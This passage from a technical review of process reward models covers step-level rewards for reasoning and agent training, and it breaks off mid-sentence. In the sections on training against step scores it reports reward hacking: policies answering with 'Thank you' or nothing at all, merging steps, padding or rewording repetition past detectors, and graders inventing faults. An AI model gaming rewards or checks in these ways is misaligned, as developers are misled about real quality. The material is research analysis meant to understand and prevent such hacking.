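The rubric and the expert knowledge in the reference answers both helped. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the models in the main tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning what it scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is a better check because its science questions have fixed answers. On that benchmark, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on ratings without a rubric by up to a relative 7%.

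These rubrics score the finished response, even when a criterion mentions an intermediate calculation. A single rubric score creates the same credit-assignment problem as an outcome reward, so *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attaches each criterion to the step it concerns and scales the rewards step by step. *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the rubric to assign credit to individual rounds of searching by agents that research open-ended questions.

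*FaithMed* (2026) uses a fixed set of criteria for medical research, based on asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. It judges each step only on the criteria that fit. For example, a search counts as acquiring evidence, while a step taken after reading search results has to appraise and apply them. The method then compares each step with others that the model took after seeing similar evidence. In the bus report, this would penalize the model's failure to appraise the press release without changing the outline's score. The method also eases the boundary problem, because each action is a step, and the context problem, because it compares steps only with others in a similar position.

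Step criteria can still reward the wrong thing. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives credit for mentioning the people, places and other entities on a known chain of evidence. A model could earn this credit by listing every name in the documents, so the method gives it only to responses whose final answer is correct. An open-ended report has no final answer to check, so it can't use this safeguard.

### Checking steps against retrieved evidence

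The most obvious fault in the bus report concerns its evidence, which a judge can check without deciding what an ideal report looks like. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a PRM to check the evidence used by models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. For each step, the PRM writes an explanation and a verdict on whether the step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.

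To make the training data, Kim and colleagues had a model write 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions, then used QwQ-32B to label the steps of the 31,728 complete attempts. They kept the steps after an error because a model can recover from a bad search by trying a better one. They then used a tree search to collect pairs of alternative steps. Each step's value combined the quality of the answers it led to with the PRM's assessment, and training made the model more likely to produce the higher-value step in each pair.

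Averaged over five sets of questions, the trained model's answers matched the key exactly 34.5% of the time. The same method without the PRM, which ranked steps only by the answers they led to, got 32.7%. Search-R1, an earlier system trained on outcomes, got 32.0%. The PRM also helped choose among 128 attempts, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the key:

| Method of choosing | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
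|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Vote weighted by VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Vote weighted by the PRO-Step PRM | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

When VersaPRM and a mathematics PRM had to pick a single winner, they did worse as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to plausible claims that the documents didn't support. A PRM apparently needs training on evidence to judge it well. The labels are less certain than the results make them seem, because the team checked 500 of them against another language model rather than experts, and the agreement was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.61).

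All five sets have short, known answers, which the tree search uses to value steps. PRO-Step is therefore good evidence for checking claims against documents, but it doesn't test open-ended work. In the bus report, a judge that checks only whether the retrieved text supports the claim would pass the 20% figure because the press release contains it, so someone still has to decide whether to trust the source.

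### Proofs: no final answer, but a fact of the matter

A long proof is a middle case. It may have no final number to check against a key, but whether each step follows is a question of fact. The premise about disagreement is much weaker here, because two competent judges who differ over a step can usually resolve their disagreement by examining it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with a fatal flaw. The grader listed a proof's faults and then predicted its score. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

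This reward has a loophole. A grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invents the fault. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second grader, trained on experts' ratings of the first one's analyses. It checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and it rates the analysis from 0 to 1. The first grader's reward became

reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the analysis

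A correct score based on an invented fault can now receive zero reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the quality ratings also came from the second grader.

The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and rates it perfect gets 0, while one that accurately explains the flaw gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for leaving it out, and the highest for fixing it.

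As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their faults. The team eventually had the first grader analyze each proof many times and the second grader check any faults it reported. A proof got a low score only if the second grader confirmed enough of these analyses, and full marks if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search that graded each candidate proof 64 times. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the final proofs.

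The grader names specific faults, but it gives one score to the whole proof and was trained on scores for whole proofs, so it is closer to a generative ORM than to a PRM. The experiment shows that a model can learn to judge long reasoning without an answer key or step labels. Step labels might still have helped, but the team did not train a grader on them for comparison.

### Exact checking in Lean

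Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, removes most of the remaining doubt about whether a proof is correct. A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. In the algebra example, Lean would accept the move from 3x − 6 + 4 = 19 to 3x − 2 = 19 and reject the move to 3x − 10 = 19. Such checking is now common for AI-written mathematics, according to "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians.

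Once a proof is written in Lean, the task has an outcome to check, and developers can use Lean's acceptance of the proof as a verifiable reward. A PRM could still help by estimating which valid steps bring the proof closer to completion, since Lean also accepts true but useless lines. Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. If a translation adds an assumption by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

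Formal tools can also provide labels for verifiers that read ordinary prose. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes FOVER, which uses the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle to label step errors automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels grounded in Lean to train a generative verifier for prose proofs. For a flawed proof, the verifier's step score is the share of correct steps it recognizes multiplied by the share of wrong steps it catches. This score counts for 70% of the verifier's reward, and its verdict on the whole proof counts for 30%.

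Suppose a proof has eight correct steps and two wrong ones. A verifier that accepts six of the correct steps, catches one of the wrong ones and rejects the proof scores 0.7 × (0.75 × 0.5) + 0.3, or about 0.56, where the 0.3 is for the correct verdict. Rejecting every step scores only that 0.3, and approving everything scores zero, so the verifier has to tell good steps from bad ones to score higher. Lean can supply the step labels for a proof, but no equivalent tool can supply them for the bus report, where the doubt is about a source rather than an inference.

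### Which claim the evidence supports

Critics of PRMs on open-ended tasks could mean that PRMs cannot work there, that nobody has shown that they do, or that they work no better than judging the whole response. The evidence counts against the claim that they cannot work. OpenPRM got useful step preferences without an answer key, and PRO-Step showed that a PRM can learn to check claims against documents, so the four premises do not rule out step judgments altogether.

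The evidence best supports the claim that PRMs remain unproven on open-ended work. OpenPRM's gains on open-ended prompts depend on a language model's preferences, and PRO-Step's gains come from questions with known answers. DeepSeekMath-V2 succeeded on long proofs, but it used scores for whole proofs rather than individual steps.

It is still unclear whether PRMs work better than judging the whole response. In OpenPRM's direct comparisons, scoring steps did better on average, but judging the whole response did better on hard chat, safety and checkable instructions. A clearer answer would come from training two copies of a model to write research reports, with the same judge and criteria. One copy would get a single score per report, and the other would get credit for each step. Experts who didn't know which copy wrote which report would then compare the reports and check their sources.

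## What happens when a model is trained against step scores

A PRM can rank solutions well and still be a poor reward for training. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, but reinforcement learning trains it to produce more of whatever scores highly, including text the PRM overrates. The policy is reward hacking if its reward rises while its solutions get no better.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a nearly perfect score. Someone choosing among eight solutions will see one less than 0.1% of the time. A training run that samples 512 responses per update will produce about 26 of them in 500 updates, and each one makes similar responses more likely. Pan and colleagues add that the policy's text becomes increasingly unlike the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

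In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With a PRM from Skywork, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With a Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which scored well because the sentence contains no mistake.

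The team reworded the trained policy's solutions, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the Skywork reward came from style. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed. AIME problems are far too hard for a model this small, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. Easier problems might have given a less extreme result.

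### Why adding up step scores fails

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its return, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. A solution with three steps, each scored 0.8, has a return of 2.4 from its first step. If the policy pads the solution with three more steps that also score 0.8, the return doubles to 4.8, although the solution is no better. In general, n steps with an average score of s have a return of n × s, and raising n is usually easier than raising s.

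Changing the scale can reverse the problem without solving it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one possible step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. These logarithms are never positive. Three steps at 0.8 add up to −0.67 and six add up to −1.34, so the policy now gains by leaving steps out.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. The padded solution and the original then both earn 0.8. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

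Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. To do this without rewriting the training software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight before the usual sum:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and they used 0.1. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so a short solution with invented scores might look like this, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline:

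| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a plan | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Make a wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Simplify the result | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores makes the plan more likely and the calculation less likely, so the policy can learn to plan without calculating. Taking the minimum score makes both less likely, as an outcome reward would for a wrong answer, but unlike an outcome reward, it does not penalize the step after the mistake.

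### The PURE experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K. When it chose among 1,024 solutions per MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. They then trained three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version used answer checks on every problem, another used only the PRM, and a third used the PRM on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them.

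With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates, whether or not it included answer checks. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The minimum gave much better results:

| Policy | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
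| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Runs with the PRM also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH as runs with answer checks alone. The combination scored highest for all three policies, but the 53.3% average depends heavily on one 40-question competition, where the combined run got nine more questions right than the run with answer checks alone. Without that competition, the two averages would be 46.0% and 45.3%. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the results don't show any later decline.

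In the PRM-only run of the larger mathematics model, the PRM's reward jumped at about update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of hacking in every PRM-only experiment. They describe three forms of hacking.

The first is planning without solving, which the sum encourages. One response to a trigonometry problem listed seven steps, each describing an identity to apply, but never worked out a number.

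In the second, the policy writes its whole solution as one step. This happened when the algorithm subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other responses, from each step's score. If the baseline is 0.2, a ten-step response loses 2.0 in total and a one-step response loses 0.2. The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Calculating the baseline per token instead of per step removed this incentive.

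The third is to write no solution. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The PRM scores each step from the text before it, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score as the reward adds to the incentive, because another step can never raise the minimum. If each step has a separate 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 60% chance of avoiding any low scores, while a one-step response has a 95% chance.

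A separate run of Qwen2.5-7B failed in a different way, even though it combined the PRM with answer checks. The run doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. Until update 360, all the long, repetitive responses were wrong. At update 361, some of these responses reached the right answer, and the answer check gave them full credit. By update 365, accuracy had collapsed. When the team withdrew the credit from repetitive responses, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed because it looked for matching strings. A PRM could in principle catch such text, but this one's training data contained none.

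### Why progress is a safer reward than value

The minimum prevents padding by discarding nearly all the step scores. An older method keeps them and arranges for them to cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses one can add to a reward without changing which policy is best. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

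bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In written reasoning, a state is the problem plus the steps so far. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and it is usually 1 for this kind of training. The bonuses over a whole solution are then

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain in the sum. With a smaller γ, the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way. Every solution to a problem starts from the same potential, and the usual convention sets the potential of a finished solution to zero. Every solution therefore gets the same total bonus, and the best policy stays the best for any Φ, even an inaccurate one.

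Progress has this form if the potential is the chance of success. The progress rewards add up to the outcome minus the starting chance, so adding them to an outcome reward changes the scale but not the ranking. Suppose a policy with a 0.70 chance of success restates the problem. A reward for value gives 0.70 for the restatement and again for every repeat, while a reward for progress gives nothing. If the policy makes a mistake that lowers its chance by 0.50 and then corrects it, the two progress rewards cancel.

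When Setlur and colleagues rewarded value under the prover, the separate model whose chance of success they measure, the policy opened its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and did not get past this habit to find better solutions. That line has a high value under a capable prover but makes no progress.

However, the theorem's guarantee fails if a learned model also supplies the last potential. The total bonus is then that model's final score minus a constant, so the policy can gain by inflating that score. A verifier that predicts progress directly has a similar weakness, because its errors on successive steps may not cancel.

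Cancellation also has a price. An algorithm that credits a step with all the progress from there to the end learns nothing that the outcome didn't already contain. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step only with its own progress:

credit = policy's chance of success after the step + α × prover's progress on the step

This gives the policy new information but loses the guarantee. Suppose α is 1 and the policy is choosing between two steps. After the first, the policy would certainly succeed, and the prover's progress is −0.1. After the second, the policy would succeed 90% of the time, and the prover's progress is +0.1. The first step's credit is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the second's is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the worse step gets more credit. Setlur and colleagues show that a good prover has to distinguish clearly between the policy's possible steps without ranking them too differently from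 the policy.

### What progress rewards achieved

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, using outcome rewards either alone or combined with rewards for progress. With the combined rewards, accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller policy and 15% for the larger. Both finished more than 7% ahead of the policies trained on outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy with a sixth to a fifth as many samples. At the time, other teams had gained only 1% to 2% from using PRMs in training.

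Progress rewards also kept the policy's attempts more varied. Given 64 or more attempts at a problem, the smaller policy was less likely to find a right answer after training on outcomes alone than before reinforcement learning. Training with progress rewards avoided this drop. Combined with a search, the trained policy solved problems that the earlier model had missed in 256 attempts. Unlike an outcome reward, a progress reward can still favor a good step in a failed solution.

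The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, and both soon overtook it. The gains lasted even though the team never updated the verifier trained on that prover. This is the strongest positive result for training on step scores, but the policies were small and every run included outcome rewards. The result supports rewarding progress in addition to outcomes, but it doesn't show that a policy can safely train on progress alone.

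Later results are more mixed. PRIME's implicit rewards, which behave like progress rewards, also sped up learning when used with outcome rewards. But progress rewards did not help in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments on hard graph problems.

### A PRM trained with no labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tests whether a PRM can do without both step labels and answer keys. The method starts with guesses about where the first error is. For a guess that it is at step j, the team writes "+" after each earlier step and "−" after step j, then reads off the probabilities that a general-purpose Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gives to those marks:

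score(j) = log p₁(+) + … + log pⱼ₋₁(+) + log pⱼ(−)

In the faulty algebra example, suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after steps 1 and 2, and "−" a probability of 0.7 after step 3. The guess that step 3 is the first error scores −0.57. The guess that step 2 is the first error scores −2.41, because the model gives "−" a probability of only 0.1 after step 2.

The team puts about 13 solutions into one text and scores the guesses for all of them together, so that each marked solution serves as an example for the next. A set of guesses could then score well just by giving every solution the same verdict, so the team penalizes a set if more than about three quarters of its guesses are "the first step is wrong" or "there is no error". The team then uses reinforcement learning to train a PRM to make guesses with high joint scores.

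On ProcessBench, the resulting PRM averaged an F1 of 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same Qwen model when it scored solutions one at a time. The team then used PURE to train three policies and compared this PRM with a supervised one, built from the same model and solutions but with human labels. The table shows when hacking began in runs of 532 updates that used only PRM rewards:

| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
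|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about update 30 | about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | before update 50 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | after several hundred updates | none |

The two mathematics models also finished with higher average accuracy than they did with answer checks, by 1.7 points for the larger model and 4.1 points for the smaller.

The policies also hacked the two PRMs differently. Those trained against the supervised PRM ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, while Qwen2.5-7B, trained against the unsupervised one, wrote one correct opening line and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must be 3 or −3. The PRM scored this response 0.99, although it lacked the answer, 7.

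To find the cause, the team trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the new PRM, but it did so by putting a full solution into one long step instead of writing nothing. The pattern of the labels seems to matter more than how the PRM learns from them, though it is unclear which feature of the pattern helps.

A PRM that is better at finding errors isn't necessarily harder to hack. Cheng and colleagues' PRM had a higher F1 (57.5) than the unsupervised PRM, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B hacked it at about update 270. The unsupervised PRM lasted 532 updates with the same policy, at twice the learning rate.

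### Correct steps that add nothing

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of reward hacking when they trained small models to answer questions about a supplied text. Their PRM checks whether the text supports each sentence of the reasoning. The models began to write sentences that passed this check but contributed nothing to the answer.

Their remedy compares each sentence with the earlier sentence most similar to it. A sentence counts as redundant if the similarity is above 0.9 and the PRM has approved it. The penalty is 0.2 for the first repeat of a given earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second, and so on. A supported sentence normally earns 1, so the fifth repeat earns nothing. A second penalty applies when the reasoning repeats exact sequences of words.

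With the full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 (here, overlap with the correct answers) of 62.3. It reached 61.1 without the penalty for similar sentences and 54.7 without the penalty for exact repetition, so exact repetition evidently did far more damage than rephrased filler. A policy can also evade the similarity penalty by rewording a repeated point until its similarity falls below the 0.9 threshold, a gap like the one in Cheng and colleagues' detector.

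Nie and colleagues also use step scores only when the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1. This blocks the crudest hacks, because a response like "Thank you" can't get any reward from the PRM. However, the method requires an answer for every training question and gives no partial credit for good early steps that lead to a wrong answer.

### Whether hacking is inevitable

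The *DeepSeek-R1* paper held that hacking is inevitable with learned step rewards. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion for training on PRM scores alone. The two mathematics models that finished training with the unsupervised PRM show that hacking can be avoided in runs of that length. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, about 20 times as many, and the same PRM might not resist hacking for that long.

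Adding outcome rewards is the most common remedy, but the evidence conflicts on how many are enough. Cheng and colleagues stabilized training with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. In the unsupervised PRM study, the same proportion did not reliably delay hacking. In one run of the smallest policy with the supervised PRM, hacking began earlier with answer checks than without them.

Checking answers on only a tenth of the problems can be too little, as a rough calculation shows. The supervised PRM gave empty responses a reward of about 0.65. Suppose a real attempt averages 0.30 from the PRM and is right half the time, and a right answer adds 1 point when it is checked. The attempt then averages 0.80 on problems with an answer check, which beats the empty response, but only 0.35 across all problems. For real attempts to score higher overall, checks would have to cover more than 70% of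 the problems, or, with checks still on a tenth, each right answer would have to add more than 7 points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that mixed rewards need complex calibration and can send conflicting signals.

Updating the verifier during training removes errors as the policy begins to exploit them. PRIME can do this without step labels because its verifier learns from outcome checks. A PRM based on human judgments would need fresh labels for the policy's latest text. At 40 seconds per step, labeling one batch of 512 responses with ten steps each would take about 57 hours. Cheng and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, generative PRMs, which might recognize empty or repetitive text but take more computation to run.

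Stopping training early takes the least work. Cheng and colleagues' larger mathematics model gained almost ten points from PRM scores alone before it began to hack the reward. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising after hacking begins. Checking accuracy on a few hundred problems with known answers would reveal the hacking, and in the runs with the unsupervised and supervised PRMs, response length also dropped suddenly when it began. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy might have learned later, and hacking can begin before the policy has learned anything useful. With the supervised PRM, PRM-only training of both 7-billion-parameter policies failed so quickly that it left no usable checkpoint to evaluate.

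These safeguards are weakest on tasks with no answer to check. For the report on free buses, developers could not mix in a reliable outcome reward or easily monitor accuracy. They could monitor length, and a drop would alert them to a policy that had stopped writing reports. But they would miss a policy that had learned to write longer reports full of claims that the PRM overrates.

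## Whether step rewards help train agents

When a language model works as an agent, each step is an action, such as opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen, running a search or editing a file, and the environment returns a result. Some bad steps are easy to spot from that result. If the agent tries to open a drawer that doesn't exist, the environment returns a message that nothing happened. Other steps are harder to judge than a line of algebra, partly because agents often see only part of their environment, which Yang and colleagues note is true of desktop applications, tools and conversations. An agent looking for a mug may have to open three empty drawers before finding it, and none of those actions is a mistake.

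### Long tasks and rare successes

Much of the research on training agents with step credit uses two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld describes a household in text and sets tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a mock shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 actions and more than 20,000 tokens, according to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025). With an outcome reward, GRPO gives all of those tokens the same advantage.

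Weak agents also rarely succeed. In their November 2026 paper on DM-PRM, a step-scoring method, Fan and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that completed 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups, so the agent learned nothing about those tasks from the outcomes. As in mathematics, though, failed attempts often contain correct steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human labelers judged 64% of the actions in failed attempts at one set of tool-calling tasks to be correct.

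The conditions that strengthen the case for step credit also make step labels harder to get. With eight rollouts after every step, Monte Carlo labels for a 50-step attempt require 196 times as many actions as the attempt itself. In mathematics, those rollouts are only text, but an agent's rollouts have to run in the environment. Each one has to start from the exact state that followed the step, which developers can restore in a simulated kitchen but not after the agent has sent an email.

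### Learning a PRM from the agent's own attempts

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, gets labels by reusing complete attempts instead of restarting from the middle of one. The method, AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. The agent attempts each task many times. For each action in a given situation, a program averages the results of all the attempts that took it.
2. A PRM learns to predict these averages.
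3. The agent trains to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version, whose attempts trained the PRM.

Suppose the agent opens the fridge as its first action in four attempts, and three of them succeed. The target for that action is then 0.75, ignoring any discount for later rewards. The target depends on how well the agent acts afterwards, so it changes as the agent improves, and each round of training needs a new PRM.

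Choudhury applied this to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had already learned from example solutions. On about 135 new ALFWorld games, the model's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds of training. When the PRM also chose among 16 proposed actions at each turn, the final agent reached 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted but not trained for the task, got 76.1%. A small model can therefore learn these tasks well from PRM scores, but it is unknown whether it learns them better than from outcomes alone, because the main comparisons don't include an agent trained with ordinary outcome rewards.

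Choudhury's other experiments suggest that exploration limited the agent as much as credit assignment did. Two of them reused the first PRM, with which success had peaked at 73.9%. In one, he kept the same starting agent but drew half of the practice situations from an expert's attempts, and success peaked at 82%. In the other, he prompted the agent to try different strategies during training, and success reached 84%.

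The PRM also needed a lot of data. When it was trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate reached 82% after about 400 updates and then fell to 70%, while the PRM's reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, and Choudhury found no efficient way to detect it. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising too. Measuring the success rate would expose the problem, but this requires running the agent through complete tasks repeatedly.

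Training on 10,000 attempts was also unstable. In one run, success fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. To steady the training, Choudhury mixed in the progress of a reference agent that succeeded about 65% of the time:

target = (1 − α) × agent's value + α × reference agent's progress

This closely resembles the combination that Setlur and colleagues used in mathematics. With α at 0.5, success rose steadily to 82%, well above the reference agent's level. But the progress estimates came from 70,000 attempts by the reference agent, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

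A variant called InversePRM needs no outcome rewards. It uses 10,000 expert demonstrations to train the PRM to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The expert here was another trained model, which succeeded 91% of the time. After two rounds, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a model that only imitated the same demonstrations. This method could help where results can't be checked automatically, but only if an expert can already do the task.

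### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, assigns credit to an agent's individual steps without a PRM. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups all the actions taken from that state and compares their returns. An action's return is the final reward, discounted for every step it took to get there. The action's step advantage is its return minus the average return from that state. One version also divides this difference by the standard deviation. GiGPO then adds the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

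Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts on WebShop that reach the same results page. In the first, the agent opens the second product, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In the second, the agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the right product. Suppose success earns 1 and each extra step multiplies the return by 0.95:

| Action from the results page | Return | Step advantage | Whole-attempt advantage | Total |
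|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first product (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Open the second product (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Go to the next page | 0.00 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The order is right, but the wrong click still gets a large positive total because the agent recovered from it. More attempts would help, because if several of them opened the first product straight away, the average return would be higher and the wrong click's step advantage could turn negative.

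Averaged over three runs, GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points with both model sizes:

| Model and environment | PPO with a value model | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

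The comparison uses nearly equal compute, because GiGPO uses the same attempts as GRPO and its extra calculations add about half a second to a six-minute training round. PPO, which relies on a learned value model, did much worse than GRPO at the smaller model size but slightly better at the larger one, so results from very small models may understate how well learned judges work.

GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because untrained agents move in loops. On a live website, a changed advertisement could make two otherwise identical pages look different. Two states can also look the same to the agent but differ in something it can't see, which makes comparing them unfair. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. If every attempt at a task fails, all the returns are zero, so there is no difference between them to learn from.

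### Asking a general model about each action

DM-PRM can give credit even when every attempt fails, because it scores each action. Fan and colleagues used Jev 1.13, a closed commercial decision model, without training it further. A decision model answers yes-or-no questions with a probability and writes no explanation. Jev receives a log of the attempt, including whether the attempt succeeded, and one question per action, asking whether that action made progress toward completing the task.

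The method standardizes the answers across all the attempts at a task and adds them to the advantage:

credit = (score − average score) / standard deviation

advantage = GRPO's advantage + w × credit

Suppose all eight attempts failed, and the scores have an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.20. An action that reaches an unsearched part of the room and scores 0.45 gets a credit of +1.5, while one that does nothing and scores 0.05 gets −0.5. GRPO's advantage is zero here, so the credit alone determines what the agent learns about the task. Each action gets credit only for its own score, which avoids the problems Cheng and colleagues found when they added up scores over later steps. But the credit isn't potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best.

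Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to GRPO, to GiGPO and to GraphGPO, a newer method that links the states from all the attempts in a graph and credits actions by how close they come to success. All the agents started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
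| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

DM-PRM raised GRPO's success by 24 and 29 points on ALFWorld and by 13 on WebShop. But GiGPO achieved most of the ALFWorld gain without a judge, adding 20 and 23 points. On WebShop, GraphGPO without the judge did slightly better than GRPO with it. Adding DM-PRM to GiGPO or GraphGPO raised success by 2 to 7 points. In comparisons with these two methods, the paper's 95% intervals exclude zero only on ALFWorld, and GraphGPO's ALFWorld figures come from a single run. In familiar rooms, adding DM-PRM to these methods lowered success on some types of task. The largest drop was on tasks that involve moving two objects, where GiGPO's success fell from 81% to 68%, though results on these tasks varied widely between runs.

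DM-PRM's advantage in training speed is clearer. On ALFWorld, GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% success after 70 rounds of training. GiGPO took 120 rounds, and GRPO alone had not reached it after 150. Adding DM-PRM to GRPO also cut the share of actions agents spent returning to places they had already visited from 43% to 24%, and raised the share spent going to new places from 14% to 38%. Agents trained with GiGPO finished more of the familiar-room tasks within ten actions, but those trained with DM-PRM completed more of these tasks overall.

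Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time. Because the agents learned to finish sooner, each run used over a third fewer actions than GRPO and took less time than GRPO or GiGPO. The gain on ALFWorld therefore didn't come from more training compute, although these figures exclude building the decision model.

### Whether any step credit would do

To find out whether the judge's accuracy mattered, Fan and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule. An action scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier action with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They compared one run of each method after 60 rounds:

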